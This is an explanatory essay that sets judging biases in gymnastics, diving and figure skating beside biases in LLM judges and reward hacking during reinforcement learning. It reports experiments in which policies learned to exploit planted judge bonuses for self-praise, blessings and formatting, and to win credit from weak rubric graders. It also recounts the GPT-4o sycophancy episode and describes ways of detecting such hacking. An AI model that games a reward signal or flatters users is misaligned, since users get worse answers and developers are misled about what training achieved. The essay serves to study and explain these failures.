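A draw also leaves the order effect in place and only gives everyone the same chance of benefiting from it. In synchronised diving, a pair that draws a bad starting position keeps it for the whole final. Kramer suggests a new draw before every round, though this would give pairs different amounts of time to prepare.

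### Two answers and one LLM judge

An LLM judge that compares two answers has to read one of them first. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses the term "position flip" for a case where swapping the answers' order changes which one the judge prefers.

In several recent tests, LLM judges often flipped their verdicts when the order of the options was swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts in 25 per cent of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76 per cent for Llama 3 8B, a small older model. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between summaries, with no ties allowed. Their flip rates ranged from 24 per cent for GPT-OSS-120b to 53 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

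The direction of the order effect varies as well. Earlier studies mostly found that judges preferred the first answer, but Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second in *BayesJudge* (2026). Among 908 comparisons in which order affected its verdict, it chose whichever summary came second 794 times and whichever came first once.

Stronger models are less affected by the order of answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 LLM judges by how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50 per cent. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) concludes that position bias has almost disappeared from the LLM judges of 2026. That probably holds for the best judges, but developers often use smaller, cheaper models to grade the many answers that training requires.

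A judge with no overall preference for either position can still change its verdict on individual pairs when their order is reversed, because errors in opposite directions cancel out on average. In one of the two studies in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), an automated judge called Jev had almost no average bias but changed its verdict on 8.5 per cent of pairs when the order was reversed. It changed only 1.4 per cent of its verdicts when it saw the same pair again in the same order, so random variation explains few of the changes.

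The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting the verdict if it is the same both times and recording a tie if it isn't. Suppose answer A deserves 7.4 points and answer B deserves 7.0, but the judge adds a point to whichever comes first. A wins 8.4 to 7.0 when it comes first, and B wins 8.0 to 7.4 when the order is reversed. The recorded tie favours neither position, but it hides that A is better.

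Averaging the scores keeps that information. A averages 7.9 and B 7.5, recovering the true gap of 0.4 points. The recovered gap is exact only if the position bonus is always the same size. With verdicts alone, swapping the order removes the position advantage but leaves many ties. DeepSeek-V3.1 would have produced ties in more than half of its summary comparisons.

Ties are most likely when two answers are close in quality, because position bias is strongest then, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). The same survey describes improving the judge itself by rewarding it during training for giving the same verdict in both orders. If judging each pair twice is too expensive, developers can choose the order at random, as in a sporting draw. Each comparison may still be unfair, but neither answer has an advantage on average.

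### Can a policy exploit order?

A policy normally can't control whether the judge reads its answer first or second, so position bias, like bias about who wrote the answer, should not influence what it learns. Position bias can't arise in a reward model that scores answers one at a time. If an LLM judge starts afresh with each answer, contrast and calibration effects between answers shouldn't arise either, because the judge has no information about earlier or later answers.

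The policy does choose the order of material within its answer. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* cites earlier findings that language models perform best with information at the beginning and end of their input. If a judge has the same bias when reading an answer, training could reward the policy for putting its strongest points at the beginning and end and its weakest argument in the middle. Swapping the order in which the judge sees two answers would not fix this, because the order within each answer stays the same.

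The findings concern how models use information, so the idea that policies learn to arrange it for a higher score is still a hypothesis. Putting the main point first is also often good writing. Researchers could test for the problem by moving a known error to different places in an answer and checking whether the score changes. If the error lowers the score less in the middle, a policy has an incentive to put its errors there.

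A policy that submits several pieces of work to one judge could also use their order as a gymnastics coach does. For example, an AI agent that sends a client five designs might learn to put a weak one first so that the others look better. Judging each design separately would remove that advantage, as long as the judge doesn't remember the others.

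## Do harder or showier performances get better marks for quality?

In sports that score difficulty separately, a judge marking quality should ignore how hard the routine was. Difficulty bias means giving a higher mark for quality because the athlete attempted something harder. The evidence for it in sport is weaker than it first appears, mainly because better athletes choose harder routines. AI researchers can avoid that problem by building a judge with a known bias. In six of eight such tests, the model in training learned to exploit the bias.

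### Execution marks in gymnastics

Elite gymnastics is a good place to look for difficulty bias because separate panels score difficulty and execution. A harder routine gives a gymnast more chances to make mistakes, so its execution score should, if anything, be lower. In *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score* (2014), Morgan and Rotthoff found the opposite at the 2009 world championships. According to Callahan and colleagues, attempting a more difficult routine raised a gymnast's execution score.

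Rotthoff repeated the test in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*, using 1,239 routines from the 2013 championships. The main problem was separating difficulty from ability, since a gymnast who can do a harder routine can probably also do it more cleanly. Rotthoff therefore compared each gymnast's routines on different apparatus with one another. If a gymnast is excellent at everything, all her scores are higher, so her overall ability doesn't affect the comparison. The comparison tests whether she gets a better execution score on the apparatus where her routine is relatively hard.

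Among the women, the answer was yes, up to a point. With both scores measured in standard deviations from the average for the apparatus, the estimated relationship is:

execution = 0.195 × difficulty − 0.147 × difficulty²

On the uneven bars, increasing difficulty from one standard deviation below average to the average raises the predicted execution score by about 0.35 points. Increasing it from the average to one standard deviation above adds 0.05, and a further standard deviation lowers the prediction by 0.25. For men, difficulty had no significant effect on execution scores.

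The steep rise at the easy end may have arisen even if every judge was unbiased, because a mistake usually lowers both the difficulty and execution scores. The difficulty judges credit what the gymnast performs, which may be less than she planned, and they usually reduce the score when something goes wrong, such as an incomplete turn. The execution judges deduct points for the same mistake. The 2013 results included at least one disastrous routine, with an execution score more than nine standard deviations below average.

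Comparing a gymnast with herself also doesn't account for differences in her ability between apparatus. A gymnast who is better on the beam than on the bars will probably choose a harder beam routine and perform it better too. Rotthoff acknowledges that the ideal experiment would assign difficulty at random.

The bonus was much larger for women from the countries that dominate an apparatus. For them, going from average difficulty to one standard deviation above it raised the predicted execution score by 0.80 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points on the bars. Judges would have to overlook faults worth nearly a point to produce a bonus that large. It seems more likely that gymnasts from these countries get an average difficulty score mainly when something has gone wrong.

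The men's results don't fit neatly with either innocent explanation. Men also make mistakes that lower both scores, and they are also better on some apparatus than others, so both explanations should apply to them too. But the difference between the sexes is only about twice its standard error, so chance may account for some of it.

Rotthoff suggests difficulty bias could change results. Larisa Iordache of Romania came fourth in the 2013 all-around final. A bars routine one standard deviation harder would have added 0.89 points for difficulty. Those points alone would still have left her fourth, but Rotthoff calculates that the extra execution points from the bias would have given her the bronze. This assumes she would have performed the harder routine just as well. The curve also means the size of any bonus depends on how hard her routine already was.

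Comparing different judges' marks for the same routine, as studies of national bias do, controls for the gymnast's ability. Callahan and colleagues did this with 4,518 execution marks from 2009, leaving out judges from the gymnast's own country. They found that extra difficulty raised a judge's mark by more, relative to the rest of the panel, when the judge's country had a trade agreement with the gymnast's. They used trade agreements as a rough sign of cultural closeness. They suggest this is because hard routines often contain new or rare moves, which judges have no settled standard for, so they must rely more on their own taste.

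The result suggests that difficulty affects some judges' marks more than others'. It doesn't show that the average judge gives harder routines too much.

### Harder dives get lower marks

In diving, the link can easily run the other way. McGee (2023), in *Maximizing Diver Score by Examining Discrepancies in Diver Competency and Judges' Marks*, studied American high school divers on the one-metre springboard, using results from 2017 to 2022. McGee measured each diver's ability by their average score before the difficulty multiplier, then calculated how far each dive fell above or below that average. The scores are sums of three judges' marks, so they run from 0 to 30.

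Divers scored above their own average on easy dives and below it on hard ones. Dives with a degree of difficulty of 1.5 typically scored 1.87 points above that average, while those of 3.0 or more scored 3.04 points below it, or about one mark lower from each judge. McGee, Downey and Berg found a similar pattern in 39,105 dives in *Sources of Bias in One-Meter Diving Competitions*. After adjusting for age and round, they found that each point of difficulty lowered the score by 3.26 points for one sex and 2.20 for the other. They list this as a difficulty bias, although it runs in the opposite direction to the one gymnastics researchers describe.

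The divers themselves are the most likely cause. McGee suggests that they attempt some dives beyond their ability and have practised the hard ones less. The type of dive also matters. Dives with a difficulty of 1.8 scored lower relative to the diver's average than those with a difficulty of 2.3. Most dives rated 1.8 or 1.9 involved a twist, and twisting dives tended to score badly.

Lower marks for hard dives don't rule out difficulty bias. Suppose a diver whose dives usually deserve a 6 performs a very hard dive that deserves only a 4.5, and impressed judges give it a 5. That mark is half a mark too high, but the judging will look harsh to a researcher who compares it with the diver's usual 6. McGee cites a 1986 study of the 1983 US indoor championships, in which judges penalised difficult dives less than expected. To measure the bias properly, researchers would need an independent measure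 of each dive's quality, such as video of the splash and the angle of entry, to check whether equally good entries get higher marks after harder dives.

### Technical and component scores in skating

Figure skating has the most striking numbers. Cheng and Gonzalez analysed 208 competitions from the 2018-19 season in *Technical and Program Component scores frozen together*. In each of the four disciplines, a linear fit on the technical score explained at least 88.9 per cent of the variation in component scores (R² ≥ 0.889). Their earlier abstract, *Figure skating scores reveal a cold hard truth*, covers over 18,000 performances from the same season and also describes the two scores as highly correlated.

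Cheng and Gonzalez interpret the link as difficulty bias and suggest that judges give better component marks to skaters with harder jumps. Jumps already dominate the technical score. In Nathan Chen's winning free skate at the 2019 world championships, seven jumping elements earned 96.25 of the 121.24 technical points. If these jumps also raised his component marks, they added more than 96.25 points to his total.

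But the data include everyone from beginners to world champions, and champions are better than beginners at both jumping and skating to music. Suppose three equally large groups of skaters average 20, 50 and 80 on both technical and component scores. Within each group, the two scores are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 5. Pooling the groups would still give an R² of 0.92, even though technical scores wouldn't help predict component scores among the elite skaters.

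The scoring system probably also creates some of the link between technical and component scores. Lower levels have shorter programmes and allow different elements, and the judges may mark fewer components, all of which can lower both totals. The technical score also includes the grade of execution (GOE), which comes from the same judges as the component marks. A judge who likes how a skater moves may justifiably raise both, but a judge may also raise both because the skater is famous.

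Ice dance is another reason to doubt that jumps explain the correlation, because it has no jumps but had the strongest correlation, with an R² of 0.944. Judges at the top of the sport can also give the easier programme higher marks for quality. In the 2026 Olympic free skate, Kaori Sakamoto earned more for quality than Alysa Liu, although Sakamoto's elements had a lower base value.

The correlation can still help coaches forecast results. Cheng and Gonzalez used it to predict that Elizabeth Tkachenko and Alexei Kiliakov, the American novice ice dance champions, would have placed tenth in the free dance against juniors in 2019. After more training, the couple finished seventh in the junior event at each of the next two national championships. Using the correlation to advise skaters is harder. Cheng and Gonzalez suggest that skaters who raise their technical scores through training will probably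 see their component scores rise too. That may be true of a skater who improves all round, but it may not be true of one who gives up choreography practice to learn a quadruple jump.

A better test would follow the same skater through programmes with and without the hardest jump and compare the component marks with base value alone.

Showmanship is even harder to study in skating, because judges are meant to reward expression in the presentation mark, and a skater who performs for the judges may deserve a higher one. With an AI judge, researchers can reward a display that has no value and see whether the policy learns to produce it.

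### A bias the performer can use

A gymnast can attempt a harder routine, just as a policy can write a longer or more confident answer. Training exploits a judge's bias towards such features more easily when they tend to come with good work. Suppose a policy writes four answers that deserve 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the judge adds 0.5 to any answer that ends by wishing the reader well. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If the 0.8 and 0.4 answers end with good wishes, the rewards become 1.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2, with an average of 0.75. Training then favours the 0.4 answer and discourages the better 0.6 answer.

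If only the worst answer ends with good wishes, its reward rises to 0.7 and the average becomes 0.625, so training still favours it, but only slightly. If the two best answers end with good wishes, training will make such endings more common even without a bonus, because they appear in good answers. The policy then has more chances to receive any bonus the judge does give.

### Planting a bias in an LLM judge

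Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a system called CHERRL, which used two LLM judges. One gave each answer a "clean" score against a rubric. The other checked only whether the answer contained a particular feature, and if it did, the policy received a bonus of 0.5. The researchers could therefore see whether a rising reward came from better answers or from the bonus.

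They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health. In separate runs, they rewarded specific words, a specific format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. They dated the start of hacking to the step by which the reward had diverged from the clean score and the rewarded feature had become common among high-scoring answers. Since any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

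To find out why some biases took longer to exploit, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. Suppose a feature appears in 20 of 100 successful answers and 50 of 150 unsuccessful ones. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, among the successful answers and 50 to 100, or 0.5, among the unsuccessful ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.5, so the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

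| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Blessings | – | No hacking |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Specific words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Health | Format | – | No hacking |

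For each kind of task, hacking began sooner when the odds ratio was higher. The pattern is weaker when the two kinds are combined, because hacking began later in the run with the highest ratio, 1.09, than in two runs with lower ratios. There were also only six runs. Even if the odds ratio had nothing to do with the timing, the order would match perfectly for both kinds of task one time in 36.

None of the six features was strongly associated with good answers. Blessings, with a ratio of 1.02, had almost no connection with quality, and self-praise was clearly associated with poor answers. The experiment therefore shows that a policy is slow to find a bias that conflicts with good work, but gives less direct evidence that it is quick to find one that accompanies good work. That is a reasonable extension, but testing it would require features with ratios well above 1.

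Wang and colleagues suggest that no hacking appeared in two runs because the features were rare in those settings, and that longer training might have changed this. The odds ratio doesn't measure rarity. A feature that appears in one answer per thousand, among good and bad answers alike, has a ratio of 1. But if the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, only about one group in 125 will contain the feature, so training can seldom reward it.

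### From discovery to habit

To exploit a bias, the policy must discover it and be able to produce the feature reliably. In five of the six runs with hacking, the rewarded behaviour rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps of the start. The exception was the format bias on instruction tasks.

To see why, Wang and colleagues asked the original model to produce each feature. It included the specific words in every attempt, blessings in 98.67 per cent and self-praise in 95 per cent, but used the required format in only 66 per cent. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 or 1.0 made little difference to the format, as the share of answers using it still took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent. Skaters face a similar limit, because they can know that judges admire quadruple jumps without being able to land one.

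If the hacking was slowed because the format was hard to produce, a more capable model that can produce such formats easily should exploit the same judge faster. The researchers trained only one small policy, so they could not check this.

The hacking also made the models' work worse. On a separate test of instruction following, the original model scored 31.7, a model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, and one trained with a self-praise bonus scored 23.7. In the health runs, self-praise reduced the score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. The other two health biases did less harm. Models rewarded for specific words or blessings still finished slightly above their starting scores, so a developer looking only at their test results might have thought training was going well.

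Self-praise took the longest to discover in both settings but did the most damage. A developer who stopped checking after 400 steps would have missed it.

Hacking is easier to spot by comparing answers from different stages of training than by reading them one at a time. For example, a blessing at the end of one answer looks harmless, but it looks suspicious when a thousand answers have all acquired one. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards from the six runs, but hid the clean scores and the bonuses. The best version of the agent estimated when hacking began to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each training step separately, missed three of the six cases.

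These planted biases are cruder than natural ones. Each run had only one bias, which added a large, all-or-nothing bonus. An ordinary LLM judge may have many small biases that interact, and nobody has a score free of bias to help separate them.

### Length, confidence and flattery

A policy can easily use length for this kind of hacking, because long answers are common, easy to write and often better, since they cover more of what the user asked. A rubric with seven criteria will usually favour an answer that addresses all seven, which will usually be longer. A correlation between length and reward therefore doesn't prove that length itself raises the score, just as the correlation between technical and component scores in skating doesn't prove that difficulty itself raises component scores. A fairer test is to pad an answer with sentences that add nothing and see whether its score rises.

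Headings and bullet points can also make a complicated answer clearer, or merely make one with little content look organised. The CHERRL results suggest that policies will exploit some formatting preferences faster than others. Adding a few bullet points should be much easier for a model than keeping to the strict structure that slowed Qwen3-4B.

According to Wang and colleagues, developers who used rubric rewards in 2025 and 2026 reported policies that learned to write at length, praise their own answers and flatter the user. These reports show that the problem arises without a planted bias, but they don't show how often it arises or how much each habit adds to the score.

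Self-praise is an extreme kind of confident tone, and it may impress judges other than the one that rewarded it. Wang and colleagues also tested their models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares pairs of answers. After training on instruction tasks, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5, even though the self-praising model was much worse at following instructions. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge favours some of the styles learned through reward hacking. But in the health runs, the self-praising model scored 8.5 and the other model scored 10.6.

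Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, by flattering them or agreeing with them when they are wrong. But people also often like an answer because it is right, and a correct answer to a sensible question will often agree with the person who asked it. Ratings from satisfied users therefore mix approval of good answers with enjoyment of pleasant ones.

This became a public problem for OpenAI after it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model praised poor ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

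OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before its release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it relied on the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to get.

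OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up reward alone. CHERRL can separate such causes because it changes one bias at a time. One bias in its health runs was a bonus for blessings, which is roughly like rewarding a pleasant tone. The policy began exploiting this bonus by step 68, sooner than any other bias in the experiment, and its answers later scored 43.2 on the health test, 4.2 points below the model trained without a planted bias.

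## What do athletes do when every move has a published point value?

Athletes can look up the value of every move in a code of points, though they still have to guess at a judge's tastes. A coach can therefore work out what a change to a routine would earn before anyone practises it. In figure skating before 2018, one skater used such calculations to win with a programme that had every jump in its second half. Others risked falling on four-turn jumps because a fall could score more than a clean three-turn jump. Both tactics were within the rules. AI policies trained on rubric rewards also learn to produce more of whatever scores points, even though they may never see the rubric.

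### Ten per cent more for late jumps

Until 2018, a jump in the second half of a programme had a base value 10 per cent higher than the same jump in the first half. Late jumps are harder because the skater is tired. The ISU's *Ladies Free Skating Judges Details per Skater* (2016), a scoresheet from that year's world championships, labels the bonus "credit for highlight distribution". The name suggests the federation also wanted skaters to spread their best moves through the programme.

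A women's free skate had seven jumping passes, each of them a single jump or a combination of jumps. Suppose all seven are worth 6.0 points, as a triple Lutz was in 2018. The total base value depends on how many come late:

- None: 7 × 6.0 = 42.0
- Three: (4 × 6.0) + (3 × 6.6) = 43.8
- All seven: 7 × 6.6 = 46.2

Each jump moved to the second half adds 0.6 points, however many are already there. Moving the first three or four makes the programme more balanced. Moving the rest makes it lopsided again but still earns the bonus. A rule that scores each jump separately can't reward an even spread, because the spread depends on where all the jumps are. To reward one, the ISU would have needed to cap the number of late jumps that earn the bonus, which is roughly what it did in 2018.

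### Gold by 1.31 points

At the 2018 Winter Olympics, 15-year-old Alina Zagitova of Russia opened her free skate with a choreographic sequence, a spin and a step sequence, and saved all seven jumping passes for the second half. According to BBC Sport's *Winter Olympics* (2018), she beat her compatriot Evgenia Medvedeva to the gold medal by 1.31 points.

Two official ISU scoresheets, *Ladies Single Skating Short Program Judges Details per Skater* (2018) and *Ladies Single Skating Free Skating Judges Details per Skater* (2018), mark every jump that received the bonus, so a reader can subtract the bonus from both scores.

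| | Zagitova | Medvedeva |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus in the short programme | 1.97 | 1.80 |
| Bonus in the free skate | 4.61 | 2.83 |
| Final score | 239.57 | 238.26 |
| Final score without the bonuses | 232.99 | 233.63 |

Without the bonuses, Medvedeva would have won by 0.64 points if both skaters had performed the same programmes just as well. But Zagitova would have had little reason to jump so late, and she might have got better marks by jumping earlier, when she was less tired.

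Zagitova and Medvedeva tied in the free skate with 156.65 points each. Zagitova's base value was 3.68 points higher, with 1.78 points coming from the bonus and 1.90 from harder elements. She landed the most difficult jump combination in the event, a triple Lutz followed by a triple loop, according to Figure Skaters Online's *Olympic Winter Games*. The judges gave Medvedeva 3.68 points more for quality, which cancelled the difference.

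Zagitova's layout drew criticism at the time, although WUWM (2018), a Milwaukee public radio station, reported that she also used the first half to show her artistry and dramatic flair. Judges who disliked the layout could mark it down under composition, then one of five component marks. Zagitova received 9.29 for composition and Medvedeva received 9.71. The gap was worth 0.67 points after the scoring system multiplied both marks by 1.6, much less than the 1.78 Zagitova had gained from the bonus. The layout may not explain the whole gap, because Medvedeva also led by a similar margin in interpretation of the music and by smaller margins in the other three components.

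### How many skaters used the bonus?

Everyone near the top saved some jumps for the second half. Among the top ten women in the Olympic free skate, Zagitova did seven jumping passes in the second half, three skaters did five and six did four. In the short programme, which had three jumping passes, three of the top ten did all of them late.

In *Balancing act*, Philip Hersh counted the late passes at several other competitions that season. At the Russian championships, three of the ten best women did all seven late in the free skate, while nobody in the top ten at the US championships did more than five. Hersh doesn't say why, but Russian skaters may have trained for the bonus more systematically. At the Olympics, nine of the top ten men did five of their eight passes late.

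Moving a jump later in the programme was worthwhile unless it made a mistake much more likely. In 2018 judges marked each element from −3 to +3. A clean triple Lutz with +2 from every judge gained 1.4 points, while a fall normally lost 2.1 and brought a deduction of 1.0. A fall thus scored 4.5 points less than a good jump. Doing the Lutz late added 0.6 points whether or not the skater fell. That bonus was 13 per cent of the 4.5-point difference, so a skater with a 5 per cent chance of falling on an early Lutz could accept a chance of up to 18 per cent on a late one.

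Medvedeva apparently decided that moving the last few jumps wasn't worth the risk. According to Rocker Skating's *Opining on Olympic ladies (part 3)* (2018), she tried six late passes at the start of the season, then went back to a more comfortable layout because the edge on her Lutz was less reliable late in the programme. Kaori Sakamoto took off from the wrong edge on a late Lutz in the same Olympic free skate and lost 30 per cent of the jump's base value.

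A sixth late pass would not have won Medvedeva the gold, although Rocker Skating thought it would. The scoresheet lists base values of 9.6 and 6.0 for her two early passes, so moving one would have added at most 0.96 points. Moving both would have added 1.56, enough to win by 0.25 if she had skated just as well.

### Why a fall could beat a clean jump

Before the 2018 changes, a quadruple jump was worth more than twice as much as the triple version of the same jump. The lowest possible grade of execution took off 4.0 points, and a fall took off another 1.0. A skater who completed the rotation and then fell therefore lost at most 5.0 points.

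The table compares those falls with clean triples, using the values in the 2018 Olympic scoresheets.

| Jump | Quad with a fall | Triple, +1 from every judge | Triple, +2 from every judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toe loop | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Salchow | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Loop | 7.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Flip | 7.3 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Lutz | 8.6 | 6.7 | 7.4 |

Shoma Uno of Japan attempted both a quadruple loop and a triple loop in one free skate. The ISU's *Men Single Skating Free Skating Judges Details per Skater* (2018) shows that he fell on the quadruple and every judge gave it −3, but it still earned 7.00 points after the deduction for the fall. His clean triple loop earned 6.30.

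Fabio Bianchetti, who chaired the ISU committee responsible for singles and pairs, told Hersh that attempting a quad, even if the skater fell, used to score more than a good triple. He was right about the loop, flip and Lutz, but a triple toe loop or Salchow with +2 from every judge scored slightly more than the corresponding quad with a fall.

A skater needed to land very few quadruple toe loops to make them worth attempting. A quad with +1 from every judge earned 11.3 points, a fall on the quad earned 5.3, and a good triple earned 5.7. A skater who landed one quad in 15 and fell on the rest would average 5.7, the same as doing a good triple every time. This ignores quads that fell short of four turns, which lost part of their base value, and any effect of a fall on the component marks.

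This happened because the maximum penalty stayed the same while base values rose with difficulty, so skaters lost a smaller share of the base value when they failed a harder jump. The worst GOE took 4.0 points off every quad, which was 39 per cent of a toe loop's base value but only 29 per cent of a Lutz's. Skaters also received the second-half bonus on jumps they fell on. Boyang Jin of China fell on a quadruple toe loop and still received an extra 1.03 points for attempting it in the second half.

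### Six quads

Nathan Chen of the United States attempted six quads in the Olympic free skate, and most succeeded. According to Hersh, the six supplied 72.41 of his 115.11 base points, or 63 per cent, not counting the easier jumps he added to two of them in combination.

Chen won the free skate with 215.08 points, 8.91 more than Yuzuru Hanyu of Japan. The judges gave Hanyu 13.64 points more for quality, but Chen's base value was 22.55 points higher.

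Vincent Zhou, an American who finished sixth at the same Olympics, could do four kinds of quad and was well placed to benefit from this. Under the rules of the time, a skater could repeat two of them, which allowed six or more in a free skate. Zhou told Hersh that this "pretty much completely destroys the program", then added that "destroy" might be too strong a word. The harder quads need a long, fast approach, which leaves less time for choreography.

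### Spins and steps built from features

A triple Lutz has a fixed base value, but the base value of a spin depends on its level. The technical panel sets the level by counting features, and four is the highest. In 2018, going from level one to level four raised the base value of a layback spin, in which the skater arches backwards, from 1.5 to 2.7 points. That gain of 1.2 was more than the 1.0 added by a grade of execution of +2 from every judge. Even a beautiful simple spin was therefore a poor choice for a skater who could add features to it.

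A skater can earn a feature with a difficult variation of the basic position, such as pulling a foot up behind the head. The feature is meant to reward flexibility and control, but the panel credits any position that meets the definition. A skater may therefore gain by holding a strained position she can barely reach, if the higher level adds more points than she loses in GOE.

Current figure skating rules stop skaters from collecting points repeatedly for a favourite spin position. Under U.S. Figure Skating's *Levels of Difficulty Singles* (2025), each category of difficult variation in a basic position counts only once per programme. Only two variations can count in any one spin, and if the skater changes feet, only two features can come from the same foot. These limits give skaters a reason to learn several difficult positions, including some that may not suit them.

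At the 2018 Olympics, the top ten women in the free skate did 30 spins, all at level four, so spin levels no longer separated the best skater from the tenth best. Medvedeva and Hanul Kim, who placed tenth, both did a level-four combination spin with a change of foot, worth 3.5 points. Their scores for it differed only in grade of execution (GOE), which added 1.14 points for Medvedeva and 0.71 for Kim.

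Step sequences have levels too, and the conditions for their features can be detailed. Under the *Technical Panel Handbook Single Skating 2010 2011* (2010), a skater could earn credit for one feature by performing two quick combinations of difficult turns. Each combination had to include at least two types of difficult turn and at least two turns in each direction.

The feature was meant to reward agile, varied footwork, and it did require a good deal of it. But to earn the credit, choreographers had to fit a prescribed set of turns into the sequence, whether or not they matched the music. As with spins, skaters who did this were following the rules exactly.

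### Is it gaming if the code asked for it?

Following the points in these ways was difficult and took more than knowing the scale of values. Olympedia, an Olympic history site, notes that Zagitova did her jumps on "tired legs", and Figure Skaters Online calls the strategy risky. She still landed every jump without a fall.

Coaches and officials defended quads in a similar way. Ted Barton, who helped create the scoring system, compared them to times in the 100 metres and heights in the high jump, because they push the sport's physical limits. The coach Alex Ouriashev, who worked with Uno, called them "the big diamonds in the ring". Giving credit for falls also makes sense, because if a failed quad earned nothing, few skaters would risk one in competition, and the jump might take longer to develop.

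By contrast, Bianchetti thought that skating had lost popularity and needed to restore the balance between athletic and artistic merit. Ouriashev and Bianchetti could agree on how many points the code gives a quad and still disagree about whether it should give that many.

Whether these cases count as reward hacking therefore depends on what the rule-makers meant to reward. If the ISU wanted harder jumps late in the programme, Zagitova did what it intended. If it wanted skaters to spread their highlights across the programme, her layout raised her score while making the distribution worse. The phrase on the scoresheet suggests the second aim, but it is weak evidence of what the rule-makers intended.

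An athlete also can't easily refuse to optimise for points. Suppose two equally good skaters both think a balanced programme is better. If only one moves three more jumps to the second half, that skater gains about two points and probably wins. If both do, neither gains an advantage, and both have to keep skating a programme they like less unless the code changes.

### Training a model on thousands of rubrics

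*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a policy trains on rubrics, the AI counterpart of a code of points. The faults it studies were already present in ordinary graders and rubrics, unlike the biases that researchers planted in CHERRL.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on more than 12,000 medical questions and, in separate runs, nearly 20,000 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, which an AI grader applied during training. The model was given only the question, so it had to learn from the rewards what kinds of answer tend to satisfy rubrics in general, whereas a skating coach can look up the value of a particular spin.

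Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. To check the graders, Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models apply the same rubrics to the same answers. Before training, the weak grader matched the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong grader matched it on 92 per cent in both subjects, but was much more expensive to run.

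The main measure looks only at what the policy has just learned. Every 25 training steps, the researchers found the criteria that the grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits

For example, if an answer gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of those credits, the exploitation rate is 40 per cent. The measure is cautious because a credit counts as exploitation only if every panel model rejects it.

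| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the policy's new credits were for things the whole panel thought it had not done.

A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy was getting better at exploiting the grader's errors, because random errors will make up a larger share of the new credits if real improvements run out. But other results also suggest that it was. The weak grader's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept almost all of its gain.

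Using a larger policy didn't help. Versions with twice as many parameters and more than four times as many gave better answers, but with the weak grader their exploitation rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

### How the graders went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four main runs and used language models to sort them by cause. The three main types of mistake were about equally common. The examples here are invented.

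- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36 per cent).** The rubric asks the answer to recommend a blood test and say when to repeat it. The answer only recommends the test.
- **Reading in something unstated (35 per cent).** The rubric asks for a warning that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy. The answer tells pregnant readers to see a doctor, and the grader infers the warning.
- **Loose matching (29 per cent).** The rubric asks about type 1 diabetes, and the grader accepts a statement about diabetes in general.

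The first mistake occurred even though the grading instructions allowed credit only for answers that met every part of a criterion. The strong grader made about one-seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. These proportions also changed little during training, as the policy produced more of the same kinds of error instead of switching to new tricks.

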